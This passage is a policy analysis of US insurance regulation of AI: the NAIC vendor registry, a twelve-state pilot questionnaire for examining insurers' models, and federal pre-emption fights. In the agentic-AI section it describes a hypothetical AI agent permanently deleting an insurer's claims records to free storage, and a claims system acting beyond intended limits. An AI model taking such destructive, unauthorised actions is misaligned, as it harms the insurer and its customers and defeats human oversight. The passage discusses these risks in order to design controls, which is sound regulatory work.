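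The revised draft of July 8, 2026, is narrower. It covers only property and casualty insurance and leaves claims handling, marketing, fraud detection and health insurers' treatment decisions for possible later phases. It has three parts:

- **A voluntary registry.** A vendor would register once with the NAIC, describe its governance and its models, and list the insurers it supplies. Participating states could then ask it for more, including validation results, tests for bias and records of changes.
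- **Filings.** An insurer's rate and underwriting filings would have to include any outside data or model it used. The vendor could file this material directly with the state and keep it from the insurer.
- **Continuing duties.** Each year a senior leader at the vendor would attest that its governance works and that its products comply with insurance law in the states where insurers use them. The vendor would also report significant changes as they happened.

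Insurers would remain fully responsible for the models they use. If a vendor refused to cooperate, a commissioner could bar every insurer in the state from using its products.

That last power led several people to question whether the registry is voluntary. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association said insurers should not lose useful tools because a vendor declines to disclose its methods. Erica Eversman, who represents an automotive education group, asked instead why registration should not be mandatory if it helps everyone. McKenney answered that other approaches would seem to need a law in each state, and the results might not be uniform, while regulators can set up a voluntary registry themselves. As with accreditation, the NAIC would rely on pressure from others, here insurers that do not want to buy a model a state might ban.

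State legislatures may still have to act. The NAIC is not subject to open records laws, but once it shares a vendor's documents with a state, that state's law applies. The NAIC promises to share confidential material only with states that can legally protect it, and the draft acknowledges that some would need new statutes to do so. Vendors also have reason to worry about security, since the NAIC had a cybersecurity incident in the summer of 2026. The incident led Yaworsky to ask for a security review of the NAIC's planned portal for reporting cyberattacks.

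Vendors' best objection is to the annual attestation. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property risk scores and supports most of the draft, said that a vendor cannot certify compliance in every state because it does not control how an insurer uses a score. The same model can be lawful in one rating plan and unlawful in another. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that companies have far more staff than regulators do, so they should attest to what they build. Both positions can be met if the vendor attests to the product and the insurer attests to its use, which is roughly what Rehor suggested. He also asked for written notice and a chance to fix problems before a state bans a product, which seems fair given how many insurers a ban could affect.

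Klarkowski of NAMIC argued that the framework duplicates what insurers already do, and said NAMIC's members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. The lack of reported trouble is hard to reconcile with McKenney's account, unless insurers are satisfied with less information than regulators want. Klarkowski agreed, however, that vendors need a way to communicate directly with insurance departments, with consistent protection for trade secrets.

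The registry would have helped with part of what went wrong over price optimization, because it would list the models of vendors that joined. It would not cover models that insurers build themselves, as Allstate apparently did. It is also unclear whether the registry would let one state learn of another's objections, as Louisiana needed to in Allstate's case. In July 2026, Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked whether states could see each other's concerns about a vendor's filing. Lapham said he was not sure the draft covered that, but agreed that the group should consider it.

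It is also unclear who would judge what vendors submit. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer, asked whether NAIC staff would assess the quality of a vendor's governance or only check that the documents were there. Lapham said this was still undecided, and that states would have to determine how much review they were comfortable handing over. The NAIC already has a team that gives states technical advice on models when they ask for it, but each state makes its own decision.

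The July draft drew 11 comment letters. In August, Lapham said he hoped to have a final version ready for the NAIC's fall meeting, depending on how the revisions went. NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) schedules the meeting for mid-November. A vote there would not bind any state. Each commissioner would still have to decide whether to use the registry, and each vendor would have to decide whether to join.

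## Examination capacity and the twelve-state pilot, 2020 to 2026

A list of an insurer's models is useful only if someone at the insurance department can read it and knows what to ask next. In March 2026, twelve states began trying out a common set of questions about insurers' AI. The NAIC now calls this set the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

### What departments could review before the pilot

Departments already have a lot to read. Pennsylvania receives about 28 property and casualty filings every working day, and a single filing can run to more than a thousand pages, as Allstate's did in Maryland.

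In 2020 the NAIC finished a white paper on reviewing predictive models, a draft of which Prince and Schwarcz had criticized. It focuses on GLMs for car and home insurance and lists information a reviewer might request, such as where the data came from, how the insurer chose its variables, and a rational explanation of why each variable should be related to risk. The list is most useful to a department with an actuary who can judge the answers.

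Departments that need help can also turn to the NAIC's technical team. Sharing scarce experts this way is sensible because insurers often file similar models in many states. But the team's reviews and the white paper both start from rate filings, so a department with excellent actuaries could still be unaware of a model that selects claims for fraud investigators.

Regulators tried to fill this gap with surveys. In 2022, 88% of 193 car insurers told the NAIC that they used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it. In 2023, 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers said the same. Sixteen states surveyed health insurers, and 84% of the 93 companies that responded already used the technology in some capacity (NAIC, 2025).

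The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first three include companies that were only planning to use AI. They also count companies instead of models, so an insurer with one chatbot counts the same as an insurer with forty claims models. The surveys showed that AI was common, but an examiner needs to know what one particular company is doing with it.

### Twelve states try a questionnaire

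In the summer of 2025, the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group proposed a set of questions called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. NAIC minutes show that in November the group asked for marked-up comments by December 2. A few days later, regulators reviewed the comments line by line at a meeting in Florida but made no final decisions, Dzurec writes in *Wrapping Up the Year at the Fall NAIC Meeting*.

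The working group later changed the document's name to reduce confusion about its purpose. Regulators can use the document in a market conduct examination, in a financial examination or on its own. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

The twelve pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Ten had already adopted the model bulletin or their own rules or guidance on AI. Florida and Louisiana had done neither, although Louisiana's actuaries had blocked Allstate's retention model a decade earlier. The pilot therefore tested the questions mainly in departments already interested in the subject, and it can't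 show how a department with little expertise would handle the answers.

Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions or add its own. Under the original plan in NAIC (2026), the states would meet monthly, but by August they were meeting almost every week. Nicole Crockett of Florida credited this collaboration for the pilot's effectiveness.

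States generally questioned insurers based in their own state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Solvency regulation follows the same practice, with the home state leading. This arrangement suits a review of governance, since a company is likely to have one AI committee for the whole country, but it suits a review of pricing less well. A company's rates in Louisiana depend on Louisiana's law and claims, which a regulator in Wisconsin has little reason to study.

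The working group gave no total in its August update, so it is unclear how many companies took part. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said in December 2025 that ten were set to join (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Each of the twelve states then approached its own companies, so the final number was probably somewhat higher, but it was still a tiny sample of the industry.

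*What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, legal advice published on Mondaq, told insurers to treat a request as a chance to shape the rules, but also as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect later examinations. A company that follows this advice will have lawyers check every answer. The pilot therefore probably taught regulators more about what insurers will put in writing than about how they run their models day to day.

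### The four exhibits

The Supplement consists of four questionnaires, called exhibits. The version described here is 5.0, which the working group introduced at the end of August 2026.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of the business, and an inventory of models |
| B | An account of its AIS Program, as answers to open questions or as a checklist |
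| C | Fifteen answers about each high-risk model |
| D | The source and use of each of 25 types of data |

The instructions in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* allow regulators to start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether they need the rest. If an examination concerns only claims, and Exhibit A shows that the insurer does not use AI for claims, the examiner can return to the ordinary handbook.

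Imagine a car insurer with four AI systems. One sets prices using two GLMs, which predict how often customers will have claims and how large the claims will be. The second selects claims for fraud investigators. The third handles claims for broken windshields, and the fourth is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The insurer treats amounts above $5 million as material, meaning large enough to change an examiner's view of its finances. Its counts in Exhibit A might look like this:

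| Area | AI systems | Models with direct consumer impact | Models with material financial impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 1 | 2 GLMs | 2 GLMs |
| Fraud | 1 | 1 other machine learning model | None |
| Claims | 1 | 1 generative or agentic model | None |
| Customer service | 1 | None | None |

The GLMs appear in the last two columns because they affect every customer's premium. The fraud model delays 2,000 claims a year, worth $3 million in total, so it falls below the threshold, but it still has a direct consumer impact because it can lead to a denied claim. The chatbot gives information but makes no decisions, so the insurer lists it but counts no models for it in either column.

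The insurer also submits an inventory listing each model's name, use, effects on consumers and the company's finances, and risk as rated by the company itself. The inventory would give regulators the model names that Louisiana's chief actuary had complained they lacked, at least for the companies they chose to examine. The Supplement's examples of relevant uses include price optimization and retention modeling, so a company would have difficulty arguing that the request didn't cover a model like Allstate's.

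In the checklist version of Exhibit B, the insurer gives the document and page where its program covers each of sixteen subjects, such as staff training, customer complaints and oversight of vendors' models. The open questions, which are more revealing, require the insurer to explain, for instance, whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system.

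Exhibit C covers high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for high risk. For each model, the insurer gives the version, vendor, purpose, limitations and date of the last test. It also states whether the model automates a decision, recommends one to a person, or only supplies information. A single question covers testing for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination.

Suppose the insurer sells in the two ZIP codes of the earlier example and charges the "unaware" prices. In Exhibit C it can truthfully say that it compares predicted claims with actual claims every quarter, that it checks the actuarial justification for every factor, and that it last tested the model in March. In Exhibit D it reports that the model uses customers' addresses. A regulator who reads both exhibits will not learn, and the insurer may not know, that $240 of the $340 price difference comes from group membership.

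### Procedures, but no results by group

No exhibit has a field for results by race or any other protected trait. The insurer describes its testing but does not have to report an approval rate, an average premium or a loss ratio for any group. Exhibit D has a row for race, but that row concerns the data used in a model, and it combines race with age and gender. A car insurer that has never collected data on race will complete the row by describing how it uses age.

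States can add a question about results, and under the model bulletin examiners may request records of an insurer's tests, but an insurer that has never compared results across groups has no such records. A standard question about disparities would also have required the states to agree on how to estimate race and which gap to measure, which Colorado has not settled even for itself. Leaving it out is therefore understandable, but without it the pilot could not show how common proxy discrimination is.

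Exhibit D may still help an examiner decide where to look. It has separate rows for income, education, job history, social media, crime statistics, voice analysis and the demographics of a customer's neighborhood. The insurer must also name the vendor of any data it bought. A model that uses several of these kinds of data deserves a closer look, and an examiner with the right skills could then request policy records and run the test that the Supplement leaves out.

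The last question in Exhibit C is about regulatory action against the company for its use of the model, such as informal agreements, fines and investigations. A question like this might have helped Louisiana when it asked Allstate about other states' objections. But the examples don't include rejected rate filings, so if a state recorded a company's filing as withdrawn, as Maryland did with Allstate's, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. Adding disapproved and withdrawn filings to the examples would solve this with very little work.

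### GLMs and the threshold for reporting

The changes in version 5.0 came partly from the pilot states and the companies they questioned. One change concerns whether an ordinary generalized linear model (GLM) should count as AI. The working group heard from a panel of actuarial organizations on this question in July. Excluding GLMs would let insurers leave out the models that set most car and home prices, but counting them in full might require an insurer to describe many models that regulators already see in rate filings.

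Version 5.0 keeps GLMs in but gives them their own columns in Exhibit A. The new guidance states that GLMs can also cause unfair discrimination and need effective governance. A regulator who sees that a company uses only GLMs can decide not to ask for more. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes the September changes as a broadening of the pilot. For GLMs, the change may reduce the work in practice, because examiners interested only in newer systems can set GLMs aside. The risk is that they will do so routinely, even though the proxy effect in the ZIP code example arises in the simplest possible GLM and credit scores became contentious long before anyone applied machine learning to them.

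The new materiality threshold is harder to defend. A regulator can either specify a dollar amount or let the insurer use its own and disclose it. In a summary of the changes, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, NAIC staff write that companies may complete Exhibit A using a threshold they specify themselves. If the insurer in the example applies its $5 million threshold only to financial impact, its fraud model still appears under consumer impact. If it applies the threshold to the whole exhibit, it can leave the fraud model off the form, even though the model delays payments to 2,000 customers a year.

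The definition of materiality comes from the handbook for financial examinations, where a dollar threshold makes sense. An examiner checking whether a company can pay its claims doesn't need to know about a $3 million problem at an insurer with billions in assets. But a dollar threshold can miss harm to customers, because a model can treat a small group badly without affecting the company's accounts.

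The same difficulty affects the risk ratings in the inventory. Version 5.0 defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before the company applies any controls. If the insurer has 10,000 customers in each of the two ZIP codes, switching to discrimination-free prices would save customers in A $1.2 million a year in total and cost customers in B the same amount. The insurer would collect $21 million either way. Because this proxy effect moves money between customers, a definition based on the insurer's losses can miss it. Other questions cover harm to consumers, and regulators can ask about models that a company has rated as low risk, but the company's rating helps determine which models an examiner looks at first.

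An easy improvement would be to apply the dollar threshold only to the financial columns and set a separate one for consumers, such as the number of people a model affects in a year.

### Burden, confidentiality and uneven use

Trade groups criticized the project heavily before it began. ACLI, the life insurers' association, marked up the draft. Another commenter suggested in a letter to NAIC that its privacy working group might be a better place for the data questions in Exhibit D. Privacy is one reason to ask about data, but an examiner looking for discrimination also needs to know what goes into a model, so moving those questions would weaken the review.

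The complaint about burden has more merit. An insurer with forty high-risk models would have to write 600 answers for Exhibit C and complete a separate Exhibit D for each line of business. If several states asked for everything, most of the work would be repetition.

Regulators made several concessions on this point. NAIC staff wrote that pilot companies had often received several parts of the Supplement because the states were testing it, and that ordinary requests might be narrower. A company with its own inventory can suggest submitting that instead of Exhibit A. A company that has already answered a question for any state can refer other regulators to that answer, which they "may accept" if it is still current.

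That last provision is the part of the Supplement most like the solvency examination system, in which states rely on each other's reports. It is weaker because no state has to accept another's work, and an answer about an AI system goes out of date faster than an answer about a company's investments. It could also spread mistakes. If the first state accepts a vague description of testing, the company can give the same description to the next eleven. The provision would be more useful if departments also shared their criticisms of a company's answers.

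Under version 5.0, regulators are to cite the legal authority for each request and the statutes that keep the answers confidential. Protection therefore varies by state and possibly by setting. A department that asks during a formal examination can rely on the confidentiality rules for examinations, but one that sends a stand-alone questionnaire may need another statute. Companies reasonably want to know which rules apply before they hand over details of a pricing model.

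The public has learned very little from the pilot. Regulators said beforehand that some information might stay confidential but that they intended to share appropriate updates. The August update covered the number of states, the schedule and the planned revisions. It contained no findings about insurers, not even anonymous totals such as how many models the companies had or how many companies could describe a test for unfair discrimination. Publishing those totals for the whole pilot would reveal little about any one company.

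The Supplement's flexibility also leads to inconsistency. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland noted that regulators can customize the templates, and that the questions cover financial risks and financial reporting as well as the consumer outcomes the model bulletin concentrates on. Two states using the Supplement can therefore ask almost entirely different questions. Ommen said in August that regulators were getting different kinds of responses even within the pilot.

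Some variation is useful in a pilot because it shows which questions work, but after the pilot it makes answers hard to compare. The version 5.0 text has no mandatory core. A short one, perhaps the inventory and the questions about testing, would let states pool what they learn while leaving everything else optional.

### When the system can act

Version 5.0 also added a definition of agentic AI, meaning systems that can pursue a goal through several steps without a person's input at each one, for example by looking up information, deciding what to do, and doing it through other software. An agentic system can issue a payment or change a customer's record, whereas a pricing model produces a number and a chatbot produces text.

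Edin Imsirovic of the rating firm AM Best told the working group in August that a modern system includes the model, its instructions, the information it retrieves, what it stores from earlier tasks, the software it can operate and its permissions. A company can change any of the other parts without changing the model, so examiners can't treat approving the model as approving the deployment.

In January, the imaginary insurer's windshield system reads a photograph of the damage and recommends a payment, which an adjuster approves. In April the insurer lets it pay claims of up to $500 by itself. In July the insurer raises the limit to $5,000 and lets the system edit policy records. The model's name and version number stay the same throughout. In January the adjuster can reject a bad recommendation based on a misread photograph. By July the same error can lead to a $5,000 payment and an incorrect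 record before anyone has looked at the claim.

Exhibit C would record only part of this history. The April change turns a system that recommends decisions into one that automates them, so the insurer's answer to that question would change if the department asked again. The July change would not affect the answer, because the exhibit has no field for payment limits or permissions. Exhibit B includes a question about how the company assesses autonomy and whether it can reverse a system's actions, but the question concerns the company's general approach. Exhibit A puts generative and agentic models in one column, so an examiner can't tell from the count whether a company has a system that drafts letters or one that pays claims.

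Imsirovic gave two examples from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In a study with the Bank of England, the institute reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of use to 65%. The number of servers through which agents could make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. In the second study, the institute gave models ten times as much computation for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without retraining.

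These figures come from outside insurance, but they support Imsirovic's narrower point that an insurer can make a system more capable, or more dangerous, without changing the model an examiner has already reviewed. They aren't evidence that insurers let agents pay claims, and extra computation may help less with a windshield claim than with a cyberattack.

The controls he recommended for agentic systems are mostly about actions. The company should test the system's permissions, log what it does, be able to stop it and return it to a safe state, and give someone the authority to overrule it. More serious actions should require more approval, so changing a policy's coverage would need more than looking it up.

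He did not think every agentic system needs the strictest treatment. Governance should depend on how important the decision is, how much the system can do alone, whether the company can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the company depends on a vendor. By these criteria, an agent that makes minor, narrowly defined changes to policies may need less oversight than a traditional model that influences who gets coverage. These criteria are a better guide than the type of technology, which is how Exhibit A sorts models.

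Imsirovic also wanted proof that controls change what happens, such as a case in which a reviewer rejected the system's result or monitoring led the company to restrict a model. He considered a dashboard weak evidence if it never led to action. Most of the Supplement's questions are less demanding. In Exhibit B, for example, an insurer states whether there is a "human in the loop," meaning a person involved in the decision. Imsirovic said this was the answer he got most consistently when he asked companies about governance, usually in conversation rather than in documents. A regulator would learn more by asking how often that person disagreed with the system last year.

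Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department warned that an AI agent could harm the insurer itself. An employee can correct a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, but the company may not recover if an agent permanently deletes its claims records to free up storage space. Mary Block of Vermont compared overseeing an agent to supervising a non-human employee, and thought insurers should plan for shutting one down as they plan for losing a key employee. Stolyarov's example is a solvency problem as well as a consumer problem, which is a good reason to use the Supplement in financial examinations too.

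In August, Imsirovic described insurers' agentic systems as mostly early pilots in low-stakes roles, such as research assistance. The states can therefore still write questions about permissions before many of these systems handle claims. By contrast, insurers had used credit scores and price optimization for years before most departments responded.

### The planned vote and the states' next steps

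The working group set a tight schedule for finishing the Supplement. It planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. According to the slides for the August 31 meeting, some states might not finish their pilots by the end of September. The group therefore expected to revise the text before it had all the evidence, and it left room for later versions to use evidence that arrived late.

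Public accounts through early December 2026 don't show whether the working group adopted the Supplement in Dallas, or in what form. Adoption would not have required any state to use it, since the exhibits are optional and version 5.0 leaves the choice of companies to the existing examination handbooks.

At least two of the pilot states have started their own projects, which the pilot's rules allowed. In November, California announced a survey of how insurers use and govern AI, what role vendors play and how AI affects insurers' operations. The state's insurance department planned a public workshop for December 15, and responses are due on December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance.

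JD Supra describes an earlier survey in which California had already asked more than 50 property and casualty insurers about automated decision tools. The new survey overlaps with the pilot on governance and vendors, so a company that took part in both may have to answer similar questions twice within a year. However, a survey can reach many more companies than a handful of examinations can. The department also treats AI as a financial risk. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that rules the department completed this fall require insurers to assess how AI, climate change and cyberattacks could affect their finances.

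Connecticut has proposed controls closer to those Imsirovic described. Insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and be able to halt unauthorized actions by their systems, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The imaginary insurer, for example, would have to be able to stop its windshield system from paying a claim above the system's limit.

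## Federal pre-emption and centralized alternatives, 2025 to 2026

While insurance regulators worked on their examination questions, Congress and President Trump were deciding whether states should regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ban on most state AI rules. The Senate removed it in July, and in December the President pursued the same aim by executive order. Neither measure exempted insurance by name, so their effect on insurance departments depends mainly on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a state insurance law normally prevails over a general federal statute.

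### The ten-year moratorium

The House put its ban on AI-specific state rules in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget and tax bill of more than 1,100 pages. The ban would have stopped states from imposing special restrictions, fees or bonding requirements on AI for ten years, but they could still have applied the same rules to AI as to other technology, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Let States Regulate Insurance AI, Industry Group Says* (2025).

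The ban would have left state rating laws in force, because they apply to a price however the insurer calculates it. Colorado's SB 21-169 applies specifically to algorithms and outside data, so the ban as written would have suspended much of it. The NAIC's model bulletin is a harder case because it mostly interprets general law but calls for a written governance program only from insurers that use AI.

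The NAIC also worried that the bill's broad definition of AI could cover spreadsheets, databases and predictive models (*NAIC Opposes Federal Moratorium on AI Regulation in Insurance Sector*). An insurer could then have argued that a department's questions about an ordinary GLM amounted to AI regulation forbidden by the bill.

If the moratorium had become law and an insurer had used it to resist SB 21-169, a court would have had to answer three questions:

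1. Does the federal statute specifically relate to insurance? The moratorium covered AI in every industry, so probably not.
2. Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance? Colorado's statute governs how insurers price, underwrite and pay claims, so it largely did.
3. Would the federal statute invalidate, impair or supersede the state law? It would, because Colorado could no longer enforce its rules.

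Given those answers, Colorado's law stands and the moratorium doesn't apply to it. The NAIC (2025) reached the same conclusion in a footnote to its December letter to congressional leaders. It still asked Congress to reject any moratorium or at least exempt insurance, because the question would remain uncertain until the courts ruled. Until then, an insurer told to change its model could sue instead of complying.

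Congress could also have changed the answer, perhaps unintentionally, by naming insurance in the text. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute letting national banks sell insurance in small towns related specifically to insurance, and so overrode a Florida law. Many AI bills define important decisions with a list that includes insurance. A court might decide that a moratorium with such a list also related specifically to insurance.

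The Senate recast the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 to remove the provision. McCarran-Ferguson gives states much less protection against a funding condition than against a direct ban, because a state that keeps its insurance law loses money but the law stays in force.

In November 2025 Republican lawmakers tried again to pre-empt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders dropped the pre-emption language from the annual defense bill in early December, according to *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*.

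### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and federal agencies to consider withholding grants from states that have such laws. It also orders a legislative proposal to preempt conflicting state laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data centers and government use of AI. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Issues Statement Regarding AI Executive Order* notes that insurance is not among the exemptions.

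An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do so. The order's tools differ in how much they threaten insurance rules:

| Tool | How it applies to state insurance law |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit claiming that federal law overrides the state's | Fails unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance or doesn't impair the state law |
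| Lawsuit claiming a burden on interstate commerce | Blocked: the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Congress had lifted these limits for insurance |
| Lawsuit claiming a denial of equal protection | Open: McCarran-Ferguson gives no defense |
| Loss of broadband or other grants | Open, if the statute behind the grant allows the condition |

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, describes possible grounds for a lawsuit, including equal protection. McCarran-Ferguson doesn't block an equal protection claim, because Congress can't exempt a state from the Fourteenth Amendment by statute. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court relied on that amendment to rule against an Alabama tax that favored the state's own insurers, even though McCarran-Ferguson protected the tax from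 a Commerce Clause challenge.

In JD Supra's *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland sees another gap. McCarran-Ferguson protects the regulation of "the business of insurance," which does not include everything insurers do. Courts have asked whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether it is limited to the insurance industry. Rating, underwriting and claims handling usually qualify. Marketing and fraud detection might not, though SB 21-169 covers marketing and the model bulletin covers fraud detection.

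The firm probably overstates this risk. Courts developed those three factors in cases about insurers' exemption from antitrust law. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court read the clause on state laws more broadly, to include laws that aim to manage or control the business of insurance. A rule about a model that selects claims for fraud investigators seems to fit, because the customer's payment depends on the result. Rules for outside vendors are at greater risk of pre-emption, since courts have often treated insurers' contracts with other kinds of companies as something other than insurance. The NAIC's proposed vendor registry may therefore have less protection than anything else the states are building.

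The federal government was slow to use these tools. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, but Sullivan & Cromwell noted in mid-July that it was still unpublished. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them sponsored by Republicans. The White House told Levy that it wouldn't target laws that protect consumers. That description could fit most insurance rules, but the order contains no such exemption.

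### The bills of 2026

Congress was considering dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Members of both parties attacked it. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum asked where the act drew the line between developing AI, which the bill would regulate nationally, and deploying it. Insurers do both when they adapt a purchased model to their own claims.

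In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would regulate companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than any insurer uses to fit a pricing model. Its preemption clause would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

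The bill doesn't mention insurance, but it would leave most state insurance rules in place, because it protects state rules on users of AI, which most insurers are, and harms such as unfair car premiums aren't catastrophic. If a state required a vendor of property risk scores to report its tests for racial bias, that protection wouldn't apply, because the vendor is a developer. The rule would still survive, because bias testing isn't one of the three preempted areas. A rule that vendors report security breaches is less certain to survive. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and doesn't require every such incident to be catastrophic. If the clause did preempt the rule, the state would have to rely on McCarran-Ferguson, which is weakest when states regulate companies that aren't insurers.

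Other bills would strengthen the states. In January the NAIC's *‘McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act’ Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026) welcomed a House bill to abolish the Federal Insurance Office, a small Treasury office that monitors the industry but doesn't regulate it. *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Restore State Authority Over Insurance*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, announced a Senate bill with the same aim. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

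### Who wants one national rule

Supporters of a national rule argue that fifty sets of requirements are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the act, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork." The argument is strong for a company that trains one general model and releases it everywhere at once, but weaker for a car insurer, which already files its rates in each state and would continue to do so. A national AI rule would save the insurer money only if it also displaced the separate questions that states ask about models.

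A moratorium offers even less, since it removes state rules without supplying a national one. In Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025), regulators complained that Congress would have "replaced it with nothing."

The NAIC's case depends on the claim that the states are already supervising AI. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes them as doing so "in a highly coordinated and consistent manner." That is hard to accept when 22 states have issued no guidance on AI. The December letter to Congress also described the model bulletin as "requiring insurers to implement written AI governance programs," although the bulletin lets insurers show compliance by other means. The NAIC is more persuasive about the legal confusion that a moratorium would cause.

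Part of the industry agreed with regulators that states should stay in charge, including the American InsurTech Council, a group for insurance technology companies. Insurance agents did too, and their association asked senators to reject the moratorium (InsuranceNewsNet's *PIA urges Senate to reject 10-Year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025)). Large insurers have more mixed interests. A moratorium might free them from Colorado's statute, but they already know how to work with state departments, and a federal agency that began with AI might go on to regulate more than AI. Their vendors gain more from preemption, because many hold no state license and sell the same product nationally.

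The threat of federal pre-emption has given supporters of binding state rules a new argument. Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, told Ross (2026) in August that an NAIC model law on AI would help preserve the states' authority, because other regulators who try to regulate insurance "don't do a good job." Congress's investigation of insurer failures had pushed the states toward common solvency standards in the same way. So far the pressure has produced more statements than rules. In April 2026 NCOIL, the legislators' association, adopted the nonbinding *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026).

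### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. He also told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state disparate-impact laws. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds.

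The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement had little direct effect on insurance, because federal agencies had seldom tested insurers' prices. Home insurance is the main exception. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the federal housing department had applied that standard to insurers over their objections. Private plaintiffs can still sue even if the President stops his agencies from bringing such cases. In 2022, Black homeowners in Illinois sued State Farm, alleging that its automated screening of claims had subjected them to more paperwork and delay than white customers. The following year, a federal judge allowed their main disparate-impact claim to proceed.

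The equal protection argument that the federal government made in Colorado poses a greater risk to state tests. That case concerned SB 24-205, a general AI law that Colorado passed in 2024, separate from its insurance statute. The AI law required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact, in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and insurance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government joined the suit, arguing that the law "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build models. Sullivan & Cromwell warned legislators that insurance rules imposing similar duties could face the same challenge.

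A state's legal risk probably depends on what it requires insurers to do after the test. The District of Columbia estimated drivers' race only to measure average premiums and losses, so its study did not change anyone's price. A rule that forced insurers to equalize average prices between racial groups would be much easier to challenge, because its target is racial. The discrimination-free price falls in between, because the insurer uses data on race to build the model but not to quote prices. A state could argue that this method removes race from the price, but the federal government could reply that the insurer still used race to set it.

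The December order also contains a related complaint that some states make AI models change "truthful outputs." The unaware prices in the two-ZIP-code example are accurate only as averages, though an opponent of a proxy rule could call them truthful.

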